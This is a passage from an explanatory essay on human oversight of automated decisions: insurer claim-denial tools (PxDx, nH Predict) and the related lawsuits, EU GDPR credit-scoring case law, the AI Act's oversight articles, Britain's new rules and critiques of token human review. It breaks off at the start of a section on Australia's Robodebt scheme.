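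PxDx fits the displacement argument poorly, because there was often no careful reviewer to displace. Reviewing a cheap claim could cost Cigna more than paying it, so Cigna paid. In 2014, for example, it was paying for a certain nerve test without looking at any patient's file. It added the test to the PxDx list, expecting to turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. The list, a lookup table, made it affordable to refuse claims that nobody used to examine. Doctors now had to sign the refusals, a new task that required almost none of their medical knowledge.

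### What successful appeals can tell us

Insurers overturn most of the denials that are appealed, which one would not expect if doctors were reviewing them properly. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a June report from the US health department's inspector general, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. According to PALTmed's summary (2026), 19 insurers denied 12% of these requests in June 2024, patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. The reversal rate was 97% for requests that NaviHealth handled, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

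Out of 10,000 requests, these rates imply 1,200 denials, 216 appeals and about 205 reversals, leaving 984 denials that nobody challenged. The 95% reversal rate may not hold for those, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some who appealed may have won by sending in better paperwork. But if even a quarter of the unchallenged denials were wrong, they would outnumber the denials reversed on appeal. The report also covers admissions, so it doesn't measure how often plans cut off a stay too early, as in Walter's case.

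A patient who wins an appeal against a cut-off may soon face another denial. According to a former case manager who spoke to STAT, her supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could start its review again. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 and lost a third within days. NaviHealth says it may issue a new denial because an obstacle to discharge has gone, or because it disagrees with the contractor that decided the appeal.

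### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and NaviHealth in November 2023 in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians. It also alleges that the company knew patients appealed only about 0.2% of denials but won about 90% of those appeals. The 90% figure is an allegation about the small group who appealed, and no court has found that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time, though the figure now circulates online as a "90% error rate".

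In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reported. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the court can consider whether the company did what it promised. UnitedHealth may therefore be held accountable for its oversight mainly because it promised human review in writing.

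The court has since ordered UnitedHealth to disclose much about how that oversight worked. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to produce records going back to November 2017 on the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of the case managers and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care. UnitedHealth must also hand over documents from its internal AI Review Board about nH Predict and name the board's members, but it does not have to disclose the software's source code. The court ruled only on what the plaintiffs may see and expressly left for later whether nH Predict was used to make coverage decisions.

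A ruling on that is some way off. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and sets a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the request came too late. The defence matters because one of the plaintiffs' theories of damages is that members overpaid for their plans, since they paid for a review by clinicians and did not get it.

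Humana, which also used NaviHealth, faces a similar suit, and Cigna is fighting one over PxDx. Cigna argues in its motion to dismiss that PxDx "simply allowed Cigna to cheaply identify claims that it had a right to deny" (quoted in InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*).

### What the law asks of the physician

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, so they cannot rely on software that ignores those circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that a plan may use an algorithm to predict a length of stay, but may not end care on the prediction alone and must first have a qualified clinician reassess the patient. A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must also review any denial made on medical grounds.

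California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent professional may make those decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The tool may not base its output solely on data about a group. Cigna's argument that PxDx isn't AI would help it little under this law, which also covers other software. But federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 probably wouldn't help a patient in Walter's position even in California.

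Neither set of rules on algorithms sets a minimum time for the physician to spend on a case, and neither forbids an insurer from grading its staff on how closely they follow an estimate. California's time limits for these reviews are maximums, meant to stop insurers from keeping patients waiting. A 1% target would break the rules only if it led a plan to ignore a patient's condition, which is hard to prove from a single file. The medical director in Walter's case cited the 16.6 days but also asserted that she had recovered enough, and a denial written that way looks like an individual assessment until someone compares it with the nursing notes. Staff scorecards and performance goals would be better evidence, but a patient who appeals a denial doesn't normally see them.

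KFF notes that traditional Medicare rarely requires prior authorisation, meaning approval before treatment, but is now testing AI tools for this purpose on a limited set of services. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies screen the requests, and a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse one. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for quality, which gives them a financial reason to track how often their clinicians approve requests.

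## Credit scoring in Europe: when a human signature does not count

On paper, a physician employed by NaviHealth ended Frances Walter's nursing home coverage. In Europe, a patient in a similar position could argue that the physician's involvement made no difference and the decision was really automated. If she won, she would gain rights that people don't have when a human makes the decision. Courts have worked out much of the law on this in disputes about credit scores.

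### What Article 22 restricts

Those rights come from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, explained that this is a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects, even though the wording suggests that a person has to invoke the right.

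An organisation may still take a solely automated decision if:

- it needs the decision to enter into or perform a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards, or
- the person has explicitly consented.

In each case the person must at least be able to state her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Organisations can base these decisions on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only in narrower circumstances. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". So the GDPR allows a fair amount of full automation, as long as a person is available afterwards and somebody can explain the result.

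All these duties depend on the word "solely", which had worried barristers for years, according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. If a bank automatically refused 1,000 applicants a day, an officer who spent five seconds signing each refusal would need less than an hour and a half a day. If her signature counted as human involvement, the bank could escape both the ban and the duty to explain.

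European regulators don't accept a signature alone as human oversight. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's data protection regulators, insists on meaningful involvement, much as the ICO does in Britain. DLA Piper adds that reviewers who disagree with the system may have to justify themselves more than those who agree. In a busy office, that alone could make the system's recommendation the final decision in practice.

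The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled similarly against Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found their involvement little more than symbolic. Uber needed to prove that the reviewers could do the job, but it had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. It also had not heard the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

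### OQ's refused loan

Uber ran both the software and the human review. In consumer credit, one company often calculates the score and another refuses the loan, which makes it harder to say who decided.

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, is a private company with data on more than 68 million people, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. It places a person in a group with similar characteristics, uses that group's past behavior to score how likely the person is to repay a loan, and sends the score to a bank or another business.

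A woman known in court as OQ applied for a loan, and the lender turned her down after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her request. She then sued in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

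SCHUFA's argument is quite reasonable as a description of who did what, since it could neither grant nor refuse the loan. But it would have left OQ without an explanation. SCHUFA would owe her none because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't give her one because lenders generally don't know how an agency calculates a score. Hubrig (2026), a Berlin lawyer, calls this arrangement organised irresponsibility in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* and compares it to ping-pong, with the bank and the agency each sending the customer back to the other.

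The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to cover the result of a calculation. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and the score affected OQ significantly because the Wiesbaden court found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract.

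This makes a loan officer's signature at the bank nearly useless as a defence for the agency. The CJEU asked whether SCHUFA had calculated the score automatically, and an officer who later signs the refusal cannot change how it was calculated. Her work matters only as evidence of how far the bank relies on the score. If she signs a refusal for every low score, the bank relies on it completely. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment in much the same way. The CJEU didn't describe anyone's work at the bank, so this conclusion about signatures is an inference from its reasoning, though a fairly safe one.

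### Accountability moves up the pipeline

Suppose the score of 640 in the earlier loan example came from a credit agency instead of the bank's own model. If the bank draws strongly on such scores, the applicant can now demand an explanation from the agency, which knows how it calculated the 640. The agency must also fall under one of the exceptions in Article 22. It usually has no contract with the applicant and may not have his explicit consent, so it probably depends on a national law that authorises scoring.

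The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that Germany had a valid law permitting SCHUFA's scoring. The relevant provision regulated how businesses use a score but not how an agency produces it. The CJEU left that question to the German court, but warned that without such a law SCHUFA would be breaching the ban. Germany has since passed new scoring rules, which take effect on 20 November 2026. Bitkom (2026), an association of digital companies, complained in February that the draft rules still failed to provide legal certainty.

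Oddly, this makes the agency's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores. A score counts as a decision if the bank always follows it, but only as information if the bank weighs it against other evidence, and the agency may not know which the bank does. The agency's staff could correct the applicant's score, but they couldn't lend him the £8,000 he wants.

It therefore makes sense to hold both companies to account, and Austria's data protection authority did so in September 2025. The energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft had automatically rejected a customer because of a credit assessment by the agency KSV1870. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, the authority found that KSV1870 had already made a prohibited automated decision by calculating the risk indicators and sending them. The authority restricted the processing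 and ordered both companies to disclose more.

A lender can also be at fault by itself. In the same month, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a finance company €492,000, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2892*. The company had used software to decide credit applications without human input, and the software had rejected applicants with good credit scores.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

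The CJEU gave no percentage. It took the finding about "almost all" low scores from the Wiesbaden court, and PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* notes that the wording of that court's question suggested the score was decisive. Other courts then had to work out how a claimant could prove that the score was decisive for a particular bank.

German courts disagreed about when a credit score counts as an automated decision. In March 2025 the regional court in Bamberg inferred from bank letters and the commercial use of the score that it was clearly decisive, and accepted that it need not be the only reason for a refusal. That June the higher regional court in Nuremberg wrote in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that a mere possibility of influence is not enough. The higher regional court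 in Bamberg went further in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026). In its view, a claim to stop automated scoring requires that the decision take legal effect directly, without a third party intervening on its own responsibility.

The Bamberg higher court's test is hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA judgment. A bank is always a third party that formally makes its own decision, so an agency could again point to a signature at the bank. Austria's supreme administrative court, the VwGH (2026), stays closer to the CJEU by treating profiling as a decision in itself if the profiling largely guides what the third party does and so significantly affects the person.

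Germany's Federal Court of Justice settled part of the disagreement on 21 October 2026. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores, and the higher regional court in Dresden had ordered it to tell them more, including how it weighted the criteria. The federal court set those orders aside because the Dresden court had not checked whether any business had based a decision on the scores. But it also made this much easier to prove. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), a claimant need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* notes that SCHUFA can rebut the presumption.

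This is a sensible way to divide the work, because a rejected customer can find out the dates but cannot see how the bank's officers generally treat low scores. Once he has shown the dates, SCHUFA has a reason to get evidence of this from the bank.

Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that people can find out how a score works only after it has hurt them. Someone who wants to correct a bad score before looking for a flat gets no detailed explanation. Hubrig expects the new German law to keep roughly the same threshold for an explanation, whereas Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the law does not make transparency conditional on a refusal. She may be too pessimistic, but courts haven't applied the law yet, so it is unclear how far it will change this.

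### What the refused applicant is owed

An Austrian woman, CK, wanted a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

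An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this was inadequate. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, concluded that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, although the company had given her no further information. CK went to court again, and the court appointed an expert, who thought she should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months on either side of hers so that she could check the calculation.

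In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. The company must explain these even if its system is complicated, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the applicant, CK, how far different personal data would have changed the result.

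An agency might tell the man who scored 640 that a missed phone bill cost him 25 points and that without it he would have scored 665. If he paid the bill on time, he knows what to contest. He still can't tell whether missed phone bills are a good guide to unpaid loans. Somebody would have to examine the model to find out, and agencies tend to treat their models as trade secrets. The CJEU requires a company that claims secrecy to give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. It rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

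A score by itself explains very little. In 2018 SCHUFA sent a German lender, TeamBank, a score of 85.96% for an applicant who wanted to borrow €5,000. TeamBank classed this seemingly high score as a "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, even though SCHUFA's database contained no negative payment history for the applicant. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA answered the applicant's questions with standard disclosures, and a court later ordered it to explain the score. The disclosures in the federal court's four cases were similar. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* describes them as tables of scores and ratings with a reference to further information online, and the federal court considered them insufficient.

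### Three ways of checking a score

Suppose two banks each have a loan officer who decides 1,000 applications. Each officer accepts everyone with a sufficient score and also lends to ten people whose score is too low, so she follows the score in 99% of cases. Whether each bank draws strongly on the score depends on how many low scores it receives.

| | Low scores | Low scores refused | Refusal rate for low scores | Overall agreement with the score |
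| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank A | 300 | 290 | 97% | 99% |
| Bank B | 20 | 10 | 50% | 99% |

If the scores come from an agency, Bank A probably draws strongly on them, because it refuses almost everyone with a low score. Bank B probably doesn't. A court that looked only at the 99% would treat the two banks alike.

If the bank calculates its own scores, the question is whether the officer's involvement is meaningful, which neither percentage can show. DLA Piper observes that a system with almost no overrides may be excellent, or its users may rely on it too much. As in the Uber case, the bank would need evidence of the officer's training and authority, and preferably of what she does when the score is wrong.

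Now suppose the bank sends the officer only borderline applications, say 100 people who score between 630 and 660, and automatically refuses the 250 who score below 630. Even if her review of the 100 is meaningful, the 250 refusals are still solely automated, because the law applies to each person's decision and not to the bank's average. The bank could have her review those 250 files too, but this would add errors if she wrongly overturns more decisions than she corrects, as in the earlier example with the 5% model. It could instead rely on the contract exception, if it can show that automation is necessary, and give anyone it refuses a real chance to have a person review the decision.

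An AI reviewer would not change the bank's legal position, however good it was. The decision would still be based solely on automated processing, because Article 22 makes no exception for decisions checked by a second automated system. Even if the reviewer reversed a fifth of the refusals, and so did far more checking than the officer at Bank A, it could not provide the human intervention to which the applicant is entitled.

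An AI reviewer could, however, change which company is accountable. If the reviewer often departed from an agency's score, the bank would no longer draw strongly on that score, and the agency could argue that it had only supplied information. The bank would then be making the solely automated decision. It would have to explain how its AI reviewer worked and employ someone who could overrule it.

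## Laws that require a human overseer and laws that allow none

The EU's AI Act will require any company that uses a "high-risk" AI system to appoint people to oversee it. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts automated decisions but doesn't require such oversight, and the Act's requirement applies even where Article 22 would let the company decide without human involvement. Britain, by contrast, now lets organisations make important decisions with no human involvement in most cases, provided that people can challenge the result.

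### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley, and its duties take effect in stages. The duty to provide for human oversight covers high-risk uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review). It would therefore cover the bank's loan model.

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider's part is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the rule on human oversight. The provider has to design the system so that "natural persons", meaning human beings, can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the means of oversight into the product, tell the deployer what to set up, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

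- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system safely, with a "stop" button or something similar

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Banks meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes on them.

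Suppose the bank buys its loan model from a software company. The company might supply a screen that shows which facts lowered an applicant's score, and a button that sends the file for a manual decision. The bank then has to choose a loan officer, train her and let her press the button. Fault probably lies with the software company if there is no button, and with the bank if the loan officer's manager punishes her for using it.

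The two articles clearly cover authority, competence and information, three of the four things that make oversight meaningful. They cover the fourth, time, only if "necessary support" includes it. Neither article requires anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors, so a bank could appoint a well-trained officer who never notices a bad refusal and still comply. A target like NaviHealth's might well breach Article 26, since an employee who risks her job by overriding the system has little real authority. To establish a breach, a regulator would first have to find out how managers applied the target.

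The provision on automation bias is also rather weak. It requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency, and in the experiments described earlier, training and warnings at best partly reduced it.

### Two people for a face match

The strictest oversight rule in Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. According to an explanatory recital in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these people may work for the same organisation and may include the system's operator.

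A second checker is useful if she makes different mistakes from the first. If each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, both will confirm only 9% when their mistakes are independent, but close to 30% when the same lookalikes fool them both. In the flight simulator experiment, two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone, which gives some reason to worry. The EDPS's report on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), recommends that two reviewers work in parallel without knowing each other's answers if the aim is to avoid this kind of bias. "Separately" in Article 14 could mean this, but the article doesn't state it explicitly.

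The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if two checks are deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring models, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for systems they already use, a date also given in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

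The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14 but slightly weakened the provisions around it. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the regulation, shows two such changes. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. By August 2027, the European Commission must also specify where product safety law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that parts of the Act's requirements need not apply to those products. Article 14 is one of the provisions the Commission can limit in this way.

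### Britain lets most decisions go without a person

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with effect from 5 February 2026. An organisation that makes a significant decision by machine alone now needs one of the old justifications (a contract, a law or explicit consent) mainly when it uses sensitive data. A British bank can therefore refuse the man who scored 640 without any officer seeing his file, but it must offer him the four safeguards described earlier, including a human who can intervene.

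These safeguards apply if there was no meaningful human involvement in the decision. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which includes credit scoring. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The ICO's 2026 draft guidance, described earlier, explains the test in more detail.

The British approach has the clear advantage of giving banks less reason to employ a token officer. In the EU, a bank that adds one may hope to escape a ban, whereas in Britain it would only avoid the safeguards. But British applicants depend more on appeals. Most American denials of nursing home care went unchallenged, and a refused borrower has less at stake, so he may be even less likely to appeal.

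In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a smaller change in the same direction as Britain's. Its draft would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may use solely automated decisions. It would also let a bank rely on the contract exception even if an employee could have made the decision. A customer can currently argue that the bank didn't need to automate because it has loan officers, but that argument would fail under the proposal. The proposal has not been adopted, and it is separate from the AI amendments of July 2026, which left Article 22 unchanged.

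California took the opposite approach in September 2026 with a law against firing workers solely on an AI system's decision. How much such a law protects workers depends on what a manager has to do before signing the dismissal. The Amsterdam court faced much the same problem with Uber's drivers.

### Green's objection to all of this

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress human discretion, and ten of those concern American risk scores for criminal justice and child welfare, including the tool used in Allegheny County. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

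His first objection is that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expects. A ban on solely automated decisions rarely matters in government, where a person usually signs off anyway, and it can encourage agencies to add someone who approves decisions without reviewing them. Discretion to override an algorithm lets people introduce their own errors. American judges frequently override risk scores that recommend release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. None of the seven policies defines meaningful oversight precisely, and the usual ways of trying to achieve it can backfire. Some studies have found that explaining an algorithm's advice makes people trust it more even when it is wrong.

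Green also describes how an algorithm can change people's reasoning even if they don't simply follow it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and others to give more weight to risk and less to everything else. A judge who believes she treated the score as just one factor may be wrong about how much it changed her thinking.

His evidence broadly agrees with the experiments described earlier, but he gives the main exception, the Allegheny County study, only half a sentence before citing other evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgments worse. The call screeners in that study could look up the facts behind the score, so the evidence supports a weaker claim than his, that reviewers usually fail if they have only the information the machine used.

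The second objection concerns oversight that fails while everyone believes it works. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, which scores a defendant's risk of being arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias in the score, so it relied on judges' discretion and required a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. As Green points out, a score that never changes a sentence is useless. If the score does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

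A human overseer can also take the blame for a system's error. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the technology had not failed, and the companies that made the system also blamed the officers. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it.

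At that error rate, even Europe's two-person check would not help enough. Suppose the two independent checkers from the earlier example each confirm 90% of true matches. Out of 1,000 matches, 960 would be false and 40 true. Both checkers would confirm about 86 of the false matches and about 32 of the true ones, so nearly three quarters of the matches that passed both checks would be wrong.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues renew the criticism five years later in *Humanwashing* (2026). They object that companies and commentators describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without explaining what the person does, and they compare the phrase to greenwashing. They advise asking what effect the person has on the decisions and what evidence there is for it.

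### Justify the system before using it

Green wants an agency to justify a system in two stages before adopting it. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove the reviewers or abandon algorithms.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report that justifies using the algorithm at all. He would forbid some uses outright, and mentions facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates. For the rest, the right mix of people and software depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show the algorithm can be trusted.

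| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The algorithm is less trustworthy** | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | People only |
| **The algorithm is more trustworthy** | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

If the plan includes a human overseer, the agency would also have to show that she can do the job. It would start with cheap laboratory experiments on ordinary people, then test the professionals who will use the system, and keep checking after launch, for instance by looking for racial patterns in the overrides.

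In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency can't use the system without its approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments must publish a report on each proposed use, and the council discusses it in public before voting.

This places the burden of justification better than most of the laws above. Agency leaders would have to defend their choice of system in advance, so they could hardly blame a later failure entirely on a careless officer. It also offers a sensible way to decide when reviewers are worth having, because one of the four cases covers decisions that too much human involvement may make worse.

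The approval stage is less convincing. A city councillor who receives a long technical report the week before a vote is also a human reviewer with limited time, little expertise and a recommendation in front of her, so she might approve nearly everything. Green admits that public participation in these decisions is an unsolved problem. The scheme also needs adjusting for private companies, since no council votes on a bank's loan model. A regulator could, however, demand the first-stage report.

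### The conditions in the EDPS report

The EDPS agrees with much of this, cites Green's article, and lists twelve false assumptions about human oversight. Some concern the technology, such as the belief that a system will hand over control when it encounters something unusual. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the driver died. Others concern how people and systems interact, including the belief that a human overseer has the power to decide. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust students' grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied. The last few concern human behaviour. The safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was reportedly watching television on her phone.

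The report adopts four conditions for effective oversight, much like those in the study of student test marking. The overseer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to act on it and the right intentions. The report makes the organisation responsible for meeting most of these conditions, through training, reasonable workloads, well-designed screens and regular outside audits.

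These four conditions work well for identifying oversight that exists in name only. The Polish employment advisers and, by their own account, the NaviHealth case managers lacked the freedom to act on what they saw. An auditor using the conditions as a checklist would probably have found this problem in both cases without examining any individual decisions.

The four conditions only partly answer the objection that people are bad at overseeing automated decisions. They are necessary for effective oversight, but an officer could meet all four and still overturn more good decisions than bad ones. The report's more practical suggestions address the objection better. It cites research in which people who had experienced system failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards. It also describes software that inserts fictional weapons into airport X-ray images at unpredictable moments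 and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them.

A bank could test an officer as airports do, by mixing 50 refusals it knows to be wrong and 50 it knows to be right into her work. If she corrects 20 of the wrong refusals and overturns two of the right ones, *c* is 40% and *f* is 4%. By the earlier formula, her review then lowers the error rate if the model is wrong more than about 9% of the time. The bank would have to spread the test over several months, because many obvious errors at once would make her unusually alert. Such a test would come much closer to providing the evidence Green wants than anything in Article 14 or Article 26.

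The EDPS accepts that these conditions do nothing to answer the objection that human oversight legitimises bad systems. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Watson's makers had counted on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it. The EDPS concludes that oversight can't repair a system that is unreliable or violates people's rights. It recommends public evaluation and approval before use, which is essentially Green's proposal, and says that unlawful systems should be banned.

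The report advises organisations to investigate the causes of a failure instead of scapegoating the person at the controls. This is good advice, but it is not binding. The AI Act may do more, because its duties fall on the provider and the deployer, not on the officer. After a wrongful refusal, a regulator could ask the bank why it gave her 90 seconds per file. But the bank could point to her training certificate and formal power to override, and without a test of results, the regulator might struggle to show that these were inadequate.

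### Could an AI reviewer satisfy these laws?

An AI reviewer can't replace the human overseer under any of the European or British rules. Articles 14 and 26 both refer to natural persons, as does the two-person check, so a second face recognition system could not count as one of the two. An AI reviewer also could not provide the human intervention that the British safeguards require. In California, having a second AI confirm the first one's decision to fire somebody presumably wouldn't help an employer, since the decision would still be made by AI alone.

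But the AI Act doesn't require a person to look at every decision, and it doesn't stop human overseers from using AI to oversee AI. The EDPS lists a transparency principle, taken from the legal scholar Johann Laux, that organisations should disclose whether their human oversight relies on AI and, if so, on what data and methods. This suggests that some organisations are expected to use AI for oversight.

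Suppose a lender makes 10,000 automated decisions a day. An AI reviewer flags 50 of them for a trained employee, who can change any result or stop the system. If she understands the weaknesses of both the AI reviewer and the model making the decisions, this could plausibly satisfy Articles 14 and 26, although a regulator might find one person too few. But the other 9,950 decisions are still solely automated, so a lender in the EU needs one of Article 22's justifications for those with significant effects, while a British lender usually doesn't.

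## Robodebt: welfare officers removed from debt decisions

Under the scheme Australians call Robodebt, the country's welfare agency, the Department of Human Services (DHS), told several hundred thousand people between 2015 and 2019 that it had overpaid their benefits and wanted the money back. Many owed nothing. DHS designed the process so that most people it contacted would never deal with an officer, whereas a borrower whom a British bank refuses automatically can ask for a person who can change the result.

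Robodebt used no machine learning. Its software compared two sets of records and applied a fixed rule to the difference. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* said it was not technically an AI system. The scheme is therefore good evidence of what can happen when an agency stops having a welfare officer's job done, but it provides no evidence on whether AI can do that job.

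### What officers did before 2015

Employers report to the Australian Taxation Office what they paid each employee. For some years DHS had compared those figures with the income that people on benefits had declared. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with wide powers, later wrote in an overview that a mismatch was only a reason to look at a file, and that an officer had to find out whether a debt existed. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces that overview at length.

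| Step | Before 2015 | Under Robodebt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing cases | About 20,000 files a year, those with the biggest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment | 866,857 mismatches from three past tax years, with more years added later |
| Reading the file | A compliance officer | Nobody, in most cases |
| Explaining the mismatch | The officer contacts the recipient | The recipient gets a letter and has to respond online |
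| Getting pay details | The officer requires them from the employer | The recipient has to find them |
| If there are no details | Officers estimate fortnightly income in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement | Software estimates it and raises a debt |

At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed about 43 years to get through 866,857 files. The government expected the measure to save more than a billion dollars, which was only possible if DHS staff handled hardly any of the cases. Like Cigna's PxDx, Robodebt made it affordable to pursue cases that nobody used to examine. But officers had left most of the mismatches alone because the files they did review had probably already yielded most of the overpaid money, according to the Commission.

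### A$26,000 spread over 26 fortnights

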